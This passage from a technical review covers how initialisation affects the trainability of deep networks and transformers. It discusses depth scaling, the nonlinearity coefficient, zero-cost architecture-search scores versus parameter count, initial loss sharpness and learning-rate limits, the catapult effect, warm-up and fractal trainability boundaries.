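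The clearest gains from the theory are in Post-LN models, where the calculation above predicts the most trouble. Kedia and colleagues trained BERT models of different shapes, making them narrower as they became deeper so that the number of parameters stayed roughly constant. They searched for a learning rate for every model. The perplexities were:

| Layers / width | Parameters (millions) | Ordinary Post-LN | DeepScaleLM |
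|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 1,024 | 185 | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| 48 / 512 | 168 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| 192 / 256 | 160 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| 768 / 128 | 156 | diverged | 18.4 |
| 24 / 1,024 | 336 | 13.2 | 14.0 |
| 96 / 512 | 319 | diverged | 11.7 |
| 384 / 256 | 311 | diverged | 12.3 |

The 192-layer model beat an ordinary 24-layer model with twice as many parameters. The 768-layer model also trained, but its extra depth was not worthwhile, since it performed worse than an ordinary 12-layer model. Its narrow width of 128 may be part of the reason.

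Pre-LN models improved too, despite their protection. With 96 layers, perplexity fell from 20.6 to 15.4. The problem in these models is the weak effect of later blocks rather than divergence. The variance of the running sum grows in proportion to the number of layers, so each new block changes the sum by a smaller proportion. Kedia and colleagues use this to explain why other researchers could remove almost half the layers of the 80-layer Llama-2-70B, starting from the deep end, with little effect on its question answering.

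They also propose dropout as a remedy for rank collapse, because it keeps the correlation between tokens below 1. I doubt that this solves the problem. In the fully connected networks of Schoenholz and colleagues, dropout also kept correlations below 1, but it reduced the maximum trainable depth because the differences it creates are random and contain no information about the input.

Other methods try to make late layers more useful. According to *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), *LayerNorm Scaling* multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l, which slows the growth of the running sum. *Progressive residual warmup* gradually introduces the blocks' contributions during training. In *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the two methods performed equally well up to 48 layers, but LayerNorm Scaling fell behind beyond 72. Progressive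 warmup kept sudden jumps in the loss close to zero up to 120 layers. Because progressive warmup changes the course of training, no one could have predicted its effect from the starting weights alone.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) compared designs at up to 512 layers. With one shared learning rate, Post-Norm models diverged from 192 layers onwards. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. Pre-Norm models stopped improving after 256 and were worse at 512, although that last result is from a single run. Tuning the learning rate separately for every method and depth did not fix Post-Norm or LayerNorm Scaling, so unsuitable step sizes alone do not explain their failures.

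Changing the architecture can make a special initialisation unnecessary even at these depths. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) replaces the skip path of a Post-LN transformer with a "highway-style" connection, and reports stable training beyond 1,000 layers without specialised initialisation. Its models also outperformed Pre-LN ones at every depth from 64 to 1,024 layers. This fits the theory quite well, because the calculation traces Post-LN's weakness to the skip path. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) still calls avoiding rank collapse at initialisation a prerequisite for learning useful features in deep attention networks, though its analysis covers only the forward pass.

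### The largest test

Kedia and colleagues checked their formulas on random transformers with up to 768 layers and widths from 128 to about 6,100, and found that the errors were within 10%. They also compared the formulas with trained models. The largest had 64 layers and 30 billion parameters, and appears to be the largest model on which anyone has tested a prediction from this kind of theory.

Gradients should grow as they pass down through a Pre-LN transformer. The running sum at layer l has a variance proportional to l, and normalisation divides each block's effect on the gradient by that variance. Each layer therefore multiplies the squared gradient by about 1 + 1/l. From layer N down to layer l, these factors multiply to roughly N/l, so the lowest of 64 layers should have a squared gradient about 64 times as large as the highest. In a Post-LN transformer, gradients would grow or decay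 exponentially. After 150,000 training steps, the gradients of the 30-billion-parameter model still closely followed the predicted curve.

That is good evidence that the starting weights have a lasting effect on a large model. It doesn't test trainability, because the model was of a standard type that trains anyway. The largest model in these experiments that failed with the ordinary initialisation but trained with the calculated one was the 96-layer BERT, which has 319 million parameters and is about a hundredth the size of the large model.

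## Scores that rank architectures before training

The formulas for trainable depth, the Jacobian and rank collapse each apply to one type of network, so a new design needs a new calculation. A simpler approach is to measure one number that can be computed for any design. To test it, researchers measure it on many different untrained networks, then train them and check whether it predicted which ones would do well.

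### The nonlinearity coefficient

Philipp and Jaime Carbonell proposed such a number in 2018, the *nonlinearity coefficient* (NLC). It compares how much the outputs should vary across the data, judging by the network's slopes, with how much they actually vary. Let J(x) be the Jacobian at input x, Cov_x the covariance matrix of the inputs and Cov_f that of the outputs. Then

NLC = √( E[Tr(J(x) Cov_x J(x)ᵀ)] / Tr(Cov_f) )

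where E averages over the inputs and the trace Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a covariance matrix, the trace is the total variance.

A linear function f(x) = Ax + b has Jacobian A everywhere, and its outputs have covariance A Cov_x Aᵀ. The numerator and denominator of the fraction are equal, so the NLC is 1.

Another example is a sawtooth function of a single number, with a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere and teeth only 0.1 high. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 1, the outputs have a standard deviation of only about 0.03, because they are spread over a range of 0.1. A straight line with a slope of 1 would give outputs with a standard deviation of 1, so the NLC of the sawtooth is about 35. The slope at any point describes the function well only within one tooth, which covers a small part of the data.

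Philipp and Carbonell use sawtooth networks to argue against relying on gradient size. The sawtooth's slope has size 1 no matter how short the teeth are, so gradients look healthy, but with short teeth even a two-layer network fails.

For a very wide random network, the NLC follows from the correlation map. Suppose all inputs have signal size q* and any two of them have correlation c⁰. The inputs then have variance q*(1 − c⁰), which the slopes multiply by χ₁ᴸ, while the outputs have variance q*(1 − cᴸ). This gives

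NLC² = χ₁ᴸ (1 − c⁰) / (1 − cᴸ)

The table shows the results of this formula for the three erf networks, with a starting correlation of 0.5. It also shows the *output bias*, which is the root-mean-square output divided by the standard deviation of the outputs across the data. A large output bias means that the network gives nearly the same output for every input.

| Network | NLC, 50 layers | NLC, 100 layers | Output bias, 50 layers | Output bias, 100 layers |
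|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 1.3 | 1.3 | 42 | 960 |
| Critical | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Chaotic | 8.4 | 94 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The nonlinearity coefficient (NLC) detects the chaotic network but not the ordered one, because the ordered network's slopes shrink together with the spread of its outputs. Only the output bias shows that the ordered network gives nearly the same output for different inputs.

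The NLC also differs between networks on the edge of chaos. A 100-layer ReLU network initialised with the He rule has an NLC of about 11, compared with 3 for the critical erf network, although χ₁ is 1 in both.

### A test on 750 random architectures

Philipp and Carbonell randomly generated 250 fully connected architectures for each of three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the smaller waveform-noise. The architectures differed in depth, starting weights and biases, activation function, normalisation and skip connections. They trained each architecture with 40 starting learning rates and used the run with the lowest validation error. The study included further experiments, bringing the total to 55,000 training runs.

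On all three datasets, the lowest test errors came from networks whose NLC before training was between about 1 and 3. The further the NLC was from this range, the higher the lowest achievable error. Replacing stochastic gradient descent with Adam on waveform-noise hardly changed the results.

An NLC in the right range did not guarantee a low test error. All networks with an output bias above 1,000 had high test errors, even those with a small NLC. Skip connections had a benefit that the NLC did not capture, since networks with them reached lower errors than others with the same NLC.

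Training lowered the NLC of most networks, but very large values stayed large. The NLC before training correlated better with test error than the NLC after training.

The NLC varied widely across the sampled networks. With batch normalisation and 49 layers, it is about 7 for SELU, 60 for tanh and 7,400 for ReLU, because each layer multiplies it by a roughly constant factor. Separating an NLC of 2 from one of 7,400 is easier than ranking several good networks, and the study provides less evidence about such rankings. Philipp and Carbonell's measurements were also too noisy to show whether an NLC very close to 1 is harmful, as one would expect for a nearly linear network.

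Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient: A Practical Guide to Neural Architecture Design*, extended the work to convolutional networks and introduced an algorithm that sets the NLC to a chosen value. The algorithm greatly reduced the test error of poor architectures with few other changes. This is better evidence than a correlation that the NLC affects test error, but the algorithm also keeps neuron values at a moderate size and their means near zero, which may explain part of the improvement.

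### Complex networks that still train

Philipp treats the NLC as a measure of a network's complexity and claims that high complexity harms generalisation but not trainability. To test this, he and Carbonell retrained the 250 waveform-noise networks without stopping early, over an even wider range of learning rates. Several networks with a very high NLC reached zero or near-zero training error, including one that needed a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁹.

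These networks generalised badly, like the deep chaotic networks of Xiao and colleagues. For most networks with a high NLC, tiny random changes to the test inputs increased the error. A high output bias, by contrast, prevented both training and generalisation.

The experiment shows that a high NLC does not make training impossible. But nobody would normally try a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, so in practice a very high NLC is still a sign that training may fail. Philipp later also found that the NLC predicts training error to some degree.

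### Scoring networks by how they separate inputs

*Neural architecture search* automates the choice of a network's design, usually by comparing thousands of candidates. Training them all takes a lot of computation; one early search used 800 graphics processors for 28 days. A *zero-cost proxy* is a score that replaces this training with a quick measurement on each untrained network, usually from a single batch of data.

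Researchers test these scores on benchmarks, which are collections of networks whose accuracy after training is known. NAS-Bench-201 contains 15,625 small image classifiers. Each one repeats a single building block with six connections, and each connection uses one of five operations, such as a convolution or a skip connection.

*Neural Architecture Search without Training* (Mellor, Turner and colleagues, 2020) introduced a score now known as NASWOT or nwot. The score is computed in four steps.

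1. Pass a batch of images, typically 128, through the untrained network.
2. For each image, write down a 1 for every ReLU unit that is active and a 0 for every unit that is not.
3. For each pair of images, count the units on which the two codes agree, and put these counts in a matrix K.
4. Take the logarithm of the determinant of K.

A ReLU network is linear wherever its code stays the same, so each code corresponds to one *linear region* of the input space. If two images have the same code, their rows of K are equal and the determinant is zero. With two images and 100 units, the determinant is 100² − 90² = 1,900 if the codes differ in 10 places, and 7,500 if they differ in 50. The idea is that a network will learn to distinguish images more easily if it already separates them before training.

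Mellor and colleagues evaluated the score with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. In NAS-Bench-201, τ was between 0.55 and 0.61. A τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order. In other collections, τ was as low as 0.22, which means 61% of pairs were in the right order. Replacing the images with random noise had little effect on the overall trend, which suggests that the score measures something about the architecture rather than the data.

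The score depends partly on network size. Doubling the number of units, with the same proportion of agreement, doubles every entry of K, which for 128 images adds 128 × ln 2, or about 89, to the score. The scores of the networks sampled from NAS-Bench-201 spanned only a few hundred points.

### The condition number as a score

Chen, Gong and Wang (2021), in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*, combined a score for trainability with one for expressivity. The trainability score is the condition number κ of the NTK, which they computed without labels from the untrained network's gradients for a small batch of images.

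The second score is the number of linear regions, estimated by counting distinct activation patterns and averaging over several random draws of the weights. *DIFFNAS* (2026) describes a recent variant called SWAP, which records which images in a batch activate each unit and counts the distinct patterns across units. Adding units can raise this count but never lower it, so it too depends on network size.

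In NAS-Bench-201, Kendall's τ with test accuracy was −0.42 for κ, where lower is better, and 0.5 for the number of regions. The two scores ranked partly different designs highly. Low κ was associated with skip connections, and a large number of regions with 1 × 1 convolutions. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked candidates by the sum of their ranks on the two scores.

The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) points out that using κ in this way assumes that trainable networks perform well and that κ measures trainability. The first assumption fails for the deep chaotic networks of Xiao and colleagues, which have an almost perfect κ but do not generalise. A search that only minimised κ could choose such networks, which is a good reason to combine κ with another score. The number of regions may not exclude them, because a chaotic network may also separate its inputs into many regions.

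The combined method took about half an hour on one graphics processor and found networks with an average accuracy of 71.24% on CIFAR-100 and 42.38% on ImageNet16-120, a set of small photographs. The best networks in the benchmark reach 73.51% and 47.31%. The most obvious alternative, picking the network with the most parameters, does almost as well, with 71.11% and 41.44% according to *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*.

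### Comparison with parameter count

The same survey reports these CIFAR-100 accuracies for the network ranked highest by each of several scores. The networks in the first collection differ in their operations, and those in the second differ only in their layer widths.

| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | Networks of different widths |
|---|---|---|
| Best network available | 73.51% | 70.92% |
| Number of parameters | 71.11% | 70.28% |
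| Zen-score | 68.10% | 69.92% |
| Jacobian covariance | 68.89% | 55.04% |
| Synflow | 62.22% | 66.84% |
| Gradient norm | 60.02% | 48.44% |

(The Zen-score measures how strongly the output reacts to small random changes in the input. Jacobian covariance measures how much the input gradients differ between images. Synflow multiplies each weight by its gradient and adds up the results, using an input of ones instead of data. The gradient norm adds up the lengths of the layers' gradients.)

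None of the four scores beat the parameter count in either column. According to the survey, the count may work well because most networks in these benchmarks have similar depths. More parameters then usually mean wider layers, which make a network more expressive and easier to train. The parameter count might lose its advantage among networks of very different depths.

*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) is a broader comparison of 13 scores on 28 tasks. It uses the *Spearman correlation*, which is the ordinary correlation between two rankings. Across all the benchmarks, nwot and the number of arithmetic operations correlated best with accuracy. Scores such as SNIP, which is similar to Synflow but uses real data, did well on NAS-Bench-201 but on average did worse than the two simple counts elsewhere. All the scores did poorly on some tasks, such as reconstructing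 an image.

They also measured how much the scores depend on size. In one large collection, the correlation with the number of parameters was 0.95 for nwot and 0.99 for the Zen-score, so both were close to being parameter counts. For accuracy itself, the correlation was only 0.47. Dividing a score by a measure of size, plus a constant, sometimes raised its correlation with accuracy slightly, as with Synflow on CIFAR-100, where it rose from 0.68 to 0.71.

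If size explains so much, comparing networks with the same budget is a fairer test. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* did this for image classifiers limited to 600 million operations, and trained the chosen networks on ImageNet. The network chosen using κ reached 73.63%, against 73.08% for the operation count and 72.87% for the parameter count. This is the best result for κ in these comparisons, but it is only about half a percentage point better than the operation count and took 37 hours of computation instead of 1.5. Five other scores, including Synflow and the Zen-score, did worse than κ, and only one of them beat the simple counts. A search method that trains one large shared network reached 74.39%.

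### Why a good correlation can fail at the top

Architecture search aims to find the best networks, but the correlation between a score and accuracy over a whole collection mostly reflects the differences between bad, average and good ones. In the survey, most correlations were much lower among the most accurate 5% of networks. The correlations for parameter and operation counts were also lower.

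Some of this drop is unavoidable. Suppose a score equals accuracy plus random error, both normally distributed, and its correlation with accuracy is 0.78 across all networks. Among the most accurate 5%, the variance in accuracy is only about 14% of its original value, but the random error is as large as before, so the correlation falls to about 0.42.

Systematic errors can make a score much worse at finding the best networks than random errors would. Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026), in *ZAPS*, compared 13 scores on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10 and found that nwot had the highest Spearman correlation with accuracy, at 0.775. Yet none of the 100 most accurate networks were among the 200 with the highest nwot scores. If the errors were purely random, more than 40 would be expected there. A random choice of 200 networks included 1.4 of them on average. Some feature that the very best networks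 lack must therefore raise the nwot score.

The best of the 200 was only about 0.8 percentage points less accurate than the best network overall, but the best of 200 random networks was slightly closer, at about 0.6 points. Synflow had a lower overall correlation than nwot, but its 200 highest-scoring networks included 22 of the 100 most accurate networks, including the best one. Overall correlation was therefore a poor way to choose between these two scores.

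Combining scores does not necessarily solve the problem. Touayouch and colleagues multiplied the ranks from all 13 scores and again found none of the top 100 architectures. Many of the scores share errors, so averaging does not cancel them. For example, parameter count and operation count have a correlation of 0.996, so using both adds almost no information.

### Adding a little training

The most successful recent methods start with these scores and then train some of the candidates. Krishnakumar and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the accuracies of 100 trained networks and used it to predict the accuracies of others. On CIFAR-100, the Spearman correlation between its predictions and the actual accuracies was 0.64 using only each network's wiring, and 0.91 using the 13 scores, with or without the wiring. Several imperfect scores can therefore predict accuracy well together if some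 trained networks are available to work out how to combine them.

Touayouch and colleagues repeatedly fitted such a model and used it to choose which networks to train next. With 200 trained networks, their method found 52 of the top 100 on CIFAR-10, compared with 31 when the model didn't have the scores as inputs. On CIFAR-100, its advantage over other search methods had almost disappeared by 500 trained networks, because those methods then had enough real results to work with.

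Yang and colleagues also combined training-free scores with evidence from training, but used no final accuracies. They averaged the logarithms of the ranks from five scores, including the parameter count, then trained about 6% of the networks for a few epochs to correct the ranking. This added about 1% of the computation needed for full training. Spearman correlations with final accuracy ranged from 0.72 to 0.95 across four collections of image networks.

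On NAS-Bench-201, early training raised the average correlation only from 0.927 to 0.946. It helped more with networks that differ only in width, where the corrected ranking beat the parameter count but the five scores together did not. Networks that start well sometimes train badly. This can show up in the first few epochs but not in a measurement at initialisation.

### Scores for transformers

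Most of this evidence comes from small convolutional networks, and some scores cannot be computed for other designs. For example, the original nwot score requires ReLU units, which, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), restricts it to convolutional architectures.

For transformers too, most scores predict accuracy no better than simple counts do. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* compared scores on 100 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and both the parameter count and the operation count correlated better with accuracy than any of the scores. *ZeroLM* (2025) reports that most scores also did not beat the parameter count on FlexiBERT, a benchmark of language models, but scores that used only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers did. This suggests that a transformer's performance depends on where its parameters are as well as how many it has.

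In 2026, Yang and colleagues combined five scores into one whose average Spearman correlation on a benchmark of vision transformers was within about 0.03 of that of a specialised score. On a benchmark of recurrent language models, both the combined score and the correction from early training were weak predictors, so Yang and colleagues claim reliable ranking only for image networks.

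## Loss curvature at the start and the largest usable learning rate

None of the architecture scores gives a learning rate. The sharpness λ is the natural measurement to use, since a quadratic loss limits the learning rate η to 2/λ. However, real networks often train at rates much higher than 2/λ calculated from their initial sharpness, and some diverge at rates below it.

### Measuring sharpness without the full matrix

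For a network with a million weights, the matrix H of second derivatives has a trillion entries. One can multiply H by a vector v without knowing these entries, because Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v. *Power iteration* starts with a random v, then repeatedly multiplies it by H and scales the result back to length 1. The vector turns towards the direction of greatest curvature, and the factor by which each multiplication lengthens it approaches λ. If the curvatures are 20 and 1, three multiplications increase the vector's component in the sharper direction 8,000-fold relative to the other.

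Kalra and Barkeshli (2023), in *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, used 20 multiplications and about 2,000 training images for each measurement. Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021), in *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, used the Lanczos method, which is related to power iteration but more efficient. It took about 40 steps for most image models, but 200 for one whose largest eigenvalue was barely separated from the rest. *Taming Curvature* (2026) proposes starting each power iteration from the previous training step's result, because the sharpest direction changes slowly during training.

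These methods are hard to use on large language models because fast attention code usually doesn't compute second derivatives. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, measure *critical sharpness* instead. They take the direction of the next training step, search for the smallest learning rate η_c at which that step would raise the loss, and define the critical sharpness as 2/η_c. They double or halve the learning rate until they have bracketed η_c, then narrow the range with a few bisections. The search usually takes five or six forward passes.

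For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the curvatures, weighted by the squared size of the gradient in each direction, so it can be well below λ. If the curvatures are 20 and 1 and the gradient is equally large in both directions, critical sharpness is 10.5 and η_c ≈ 0.19. However, repeated steps diverge at any learning rate above 0.1. At a rate of 0.15, the first step lowers the loss and the second raises it.

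### Depth, width and weight variance

In a wide network with a squared-error loss, the sharpness is close to the largest eigenvalue of the NTK, which grows in proportion to depth at the edge of chaos. This eigenvalue also grows in proportion to width if one trains the weights directly instead of the rescaled variables used in the infinite-width theory. Iyer, Hanin and Rolnick (2022), in *Maximal Initial Learning Rates in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the average initial sharpness of wide ReLU networks under the He rule is at most a constant times depth × width, which matches this scaling.

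Halving the weight variance from 2/N to 1/N divides this bound by 2^(L/2), or about 33,000 for 30 layers, so the 2/λ limit would permit very large learning rates. But He and colleagues' 30-layer network failed to learn at all at this variance, because its signal faded. A network can therefore have low initial sharpness because its output hardly responds to its weights, and still be hard to train.

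When Gilmer and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by 1.5 in a wide residual network without batch normalisation, the sharpness rose and the learning rate above which training diverged fell from about 0.1 to 0.01.

Iyer and colleagues also measured the largest usable rate directly, by searching for the highest constant learning rate at which each network matched the accuracy of a linear classifier within ten epochs (92.5% on MNIST and 34% on CIFAR-10). They tested networks with 5 to 30 layers, using 25 random initialisations of each, and trained the input layer at a hundredth of the other layers' rate. In sufficiently wide networks, the largest rate was proportional to (depth × width)^(−α), with α around 0.7. Doubling both depth and width therefore reduces it to about 38% of its original value, rather than the 25% that inverse proportion to depth × width would give.

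Iyer and colleagues found that the largest usable learning rate was above 2/λ in every network for which they compared the two. They suggest that this is because the sharpness of networks initialised with the He rule drops steeply at the very beginning of training, whereas the quadratic formula assumes that it stays constant.

### The catapult effect

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explained how a network can survive a learning rate above 2/λ. Their simplest model is a linear network with one input, one output and n hidden neurons. Its output on the input 1 is f = u·v/√n, where u and v are the two layers of weights, the target is 0, and the loss is f²/2. The NTK is then a single number, λ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n, which serves as the measure of curvature. One step of gradient descent changes f and λ to

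f′ = f (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)

λ′ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

These equations are exact. At infinite width the terms divided by n vanish, so λ stays constant and f diverges if ηλ is above 2. At finite width f also grows at first, but once f² is comparable to n, λ starts to fall if ηλ is below 4. When λ has fallen below 2/η, the loss shrinks to zero. This growth and subsequent decay of the loss is called the *catapult effect*.

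For example, if n = 1,000, f = 1 and λ = 2 at the start, and η = 1.25, then ηλ = 2.5 and the loss rises for seven steps, to about 110 times its starting value. By the eleventh step it is lower than at the start, and λ ends at about half its initial value. A wider network needs more steps, but only in proportion to ln n, because f grows exponentially until the correction takes effect. If ηλ starts above 4, λ increases instead and training diverges.

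Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three outcomes in deep networks trained with a squared-error loss: ordinary convergence, a catapult and divergence. In ReLU networks, divergence began at a learning rate of about 12/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial curvature, compared with 4/λ₀ in the model. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) compares the change at 2/λ₀ to a phase transition because the change becomes sharper as width increases.

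For a fixed number of training steps, the best test accuracy always came at learning rates above 2/λ₀. This comparison favours high rates, because a network trained at a low rate has changed its weights less by the last step. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore also gave each run a number of steps inversely proportional to its learning rate. The advantage of high rates then disappeared for a convolutional network but remained for a wide residual network whose rate they lowered at the end of training. A catapult therefore leads to a flatter region but does not always improve generalisation.

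### Learning-rate thresholds in units of the initial sharpness

Kalra and Barkeshli mapped these outcomes for networks of different depths and widths. They wrote the learning rate as c/λ₀, so that c = 2 is the quadratic limit, and increased c in steps of about 7%. As c increases, the first few training steps go through four phases:

- both the loss and the sharpness fall;
- the loss rises before falling, while the sharpness falls throughout;
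- both rise before falling;
- training diverges.

The boundaries between these phases differ greatly between architectures. For two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a squared-error loss, they were:

| Network | Loss first rises at | Sharpness first rises at | Largest c without divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, 512 channels | 2.8 | 5.7 | 17 |
| 10 layers, 128 channels | 37 | 39 | 49 |

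In the deeper, narrower network, the loss falls from the first step even at c = 30, which is 15 times the quadratic limit. The catapult phases occupy only a small range of c just below divergence. Across fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, the smallest c at which the loss rose was about 2 for very wide networks and higher for deeper or narrower ones. The largest usable c also increased with depth, but greater width could raise or lower it. These thresholds are relative to λ₀, so a higher threshold does not necessarily mean a higher learning rate.

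A term in the two-layer model may explain why the loss first rises at a larger c in narrow networks. The term, η²f²/n, is positive and partly cancels −ηλ, and it is larger when n is small. In Kalra and Barkeshli's simulations of the model, the loss first rose at c = 2.1 with 512 hidden neurons and at c = 3.7 with two. The term vanishes if the output starts at zero. When Kalra and Barkeshli set the initial output of deep networks to zero, the threshold at which the loss first rises no longer depended on depth or width.

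Kalra and Barkeshli measured the sharpness of deep networks after about 200/c steps, once the initial changes had settled. It hardly depended on the learning rate below c ≈ 2, but dropped abruptly above that value. Even in deep networks, the learning rate therefore begins to reshape the loss around the weights at about 2/λ₀, though training may fail only at much higher rates.

They also questioned the idea that a catapult moves the weights from one valley to another. For a range of learning rates, the loss rose above its initial value during training but never exceeded that value on the straight line from the starting weights to the weights after the catapult.

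Forecasting with these thresholds requires knowing their values for the architecture in question. The published values are averages over ten initialisations, and the thresholds varied more between initialisations in deeper and narrower networks. Kalra and Barkeshli used plain stochastic gradient descent and critical initialisation. In fully connected networks, their results apply only if the width is at least about 16 times the depth. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the loss first rose at about c = 4 in wide networks.

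### Warm-up and better starting weights

*Warm-up* means starting with a learning rate near zero and raising it to its peak during early training. Gilmer and colleagues tested whether warm-up helps because it lowers the sharpness, as better starting weights might. They trained image classifiers and transformers, mostly with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and tracked the sharpness from initialisation onwards.

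A wide residual network without batch normalisation diverged within three steps at a learning rate (η) of 0.1. With 1,000 steps of warm-up, it trained successfully and reached a final test accuracy of 97.2%. Its sharpness fell as η rose, staying close to 2/η for much of the warm-up. The network also trained without warm-up, reaching 97.1%, when it was initialised with MetaInit, a method that adjusts the starting weights to reduce curvature.

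On ImageNet, a 50-layer residual network without batch normalisation reached 76.2% accuracy with warm-up, compared with 76.0% to 76.2% for three specialised initialisation methods. Warm-up alone was not enough to train a transformer without layer normalisation, whose initial gradient had a length of around 10²⁰. As well as using warm-up, reducing the initial weights to a quarter of their size and capping the gradient made it score slightly higher on translation than the ordinary transformer.

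These results show that warm-up can often replace a special initialisation. The evidence that it does so by lowering sharpness is weaker, because Gilmer and colleagues did not vary sharpness alone. But the timing fits this explanation well, since every successful run entered the region where λ is at or only slightly above 2/η, and every diverging run was outside it shortly before the end.

Initial sharpness was a less reliable predictor. Some models trained despite starting above 2/η. Several others, including Pre-LN and Post-LN transformers and a residual network initialised with MetaInit, started below it, but their sharpness rose rapidly during the first steps and they diverged. Batch normalisation raised the initial sharpness of one type of image classifier, yet with warm-up the normalised version could train at higher learning rates than the version without normalisation.

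In Gilmer and colleagues' explanation of warm-up, training becomes unstable when η slightly exceeds 2/λ, and the weights oscillate until they reach a flatter region. Iyer and colleagues found that sharpness can also fall without this instability. In one of their networks, it dropped even though it started well below 2/η. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) includes both mechanisms. In some networks, sharpness falls by itself early in training, and warm-up gives it time to do so. In others, the rising learning rate triggers instabilities that reduce it.

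*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) found that sharpness in language models was extremely low at initialisation, rose steeply after the first update and then declined over a long period. A learning rate set from the initial value would therefore be dangerously high. The paper proposes a warm-up long enough for the sharpness to decline, and the best length was 1,024 steps at both peak learning rates tested. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) also reports an early decline in sharpness in a language model with 70 million parameters, and finds that the initial sharpness depends on how the starting weights scale with depth.

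Warm-up may also help for a reason unrelated to instability. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) analyses a quadratic loss with one sharp and one flat direction, with all the initial error in the sharp one. Large steps remove this error quickly, but the noise from sampling small batches transfers some of it to the flat direction, where it decays much more slowly. Warm-up removes the error more slowly at first but transfers less of it, so the loss is higher early on and lower later. Without sampling noise, warm-up is worse throughout training in this model. So if warm-up helps, that doesn't prove the initial sharpness was too high.

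### How training forgets the initial sharpness

After the early changes, sharpness usually climbs to about 2/η, as in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues. In *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), the sharpness of a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 at η = 0.5 levelled off near 4. A catapult first lowers the sharpness, which only delays this rise. Two networks with very different initial sharpness can therefore end up with the same sharpness if they train at the same learning rate.

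Gilmer and colleagues compared a network initialised with GradInit, another method for choosing flatter starting weights, with one that used warm-up and gradient clipping. Within a few steps of ordinary training, the two networks had nearly identical sharpness. After 3,000 steps, the learning rate almost completely determined MetaInit's measure of curvature, whichever initialisation they had used.

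Training does not always erase the effect of the initial sharpness. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, so it may never reach 2/η. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), sharpness rises only if the level at which it would stabilise is above its initial value. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) explains how training remains stable at 2/η but does not explain why sharpness rises towards that level.

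Large models behave similarly, with some exceptions. Kalra and colleagues found that sharpness rose across saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from early to late in its training. In smaller language models, sharpness fell during learning-rate warm-up, stayed level while the rate was constant and rose when the rate decreased. They trained these models with a version of Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, so the relevant sharpness includes that rescaling. The limit on this sharpness is 38/η instead of 2/η at Adam's common momentum setting of 0.9 and without weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights).

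Cai tested models with up to 787 million parameters by replacing the loss with its local quadratic approximation, after removing the effect of negative curvature. In one example, the approximation was stable at the learning rate used in training but diverged at a rate 20% higher. Training was usually this close to the limit, except when the learning rate had become very small or the batch size was below a certain threshold.

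A forecast from the initial sharpness therefore applies mainly to the first few steps. If the sharpness is high, the network will probably be unstable when training starts at the full learning rate, although warm-up may prevent this. A low value does not rule out instability later. Tracking the sharpness slightly longer takes little compute. A training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes and a measurement of critical sharpness about as much as six, so measuring it at each of the first 100 steps takes about as much as 200 extra training steps.

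### A fractal boundary

Even a perfect measurement of the starting state might not give a simple rule for which learning rates work. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) examined the boundary between settings where training succeeds and settings where it diverges. He used a network with 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 neurons and one output (272 weights). In the basic experiment, the network used tanh activations and was trained on 272 random examples by full-batch gradient descent, usually for 500 steps.

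Sohl-Dickstein kept the starting weights and the data fixed and varied only the learning rates of the two layers. He trained the network at every point of a 4,096 × 4,096 grid, coloured each point according to whether training converged or diverged, and then zoomed in on part of the boundary. He repeated this about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time, until rounding errors in 64-bit numbers became visible. New detail kept appearing along the boundary over more than ten orders of magnitude.

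The result held in all six versions of the experiment, which included ReLU and linear networks, small random batches, a single training example, and a grid that varied the mean of the starting weights instead of one learning rate. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), the fractal dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, where a smooth curve has dimension 1 and a region of the plane has dimension 2. A run counted as converged if its last 20 losses averaged less than the starting loss, a much weaker requirement than low training error. The same paper reports a similar boundary for small changes in the settings of transformers that generate text.

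A fractal trainability boundary can arise without a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) added ripples to simple loss functions and found that the boundary became fractal once the ripples were strong enough to make the loss non-convex.

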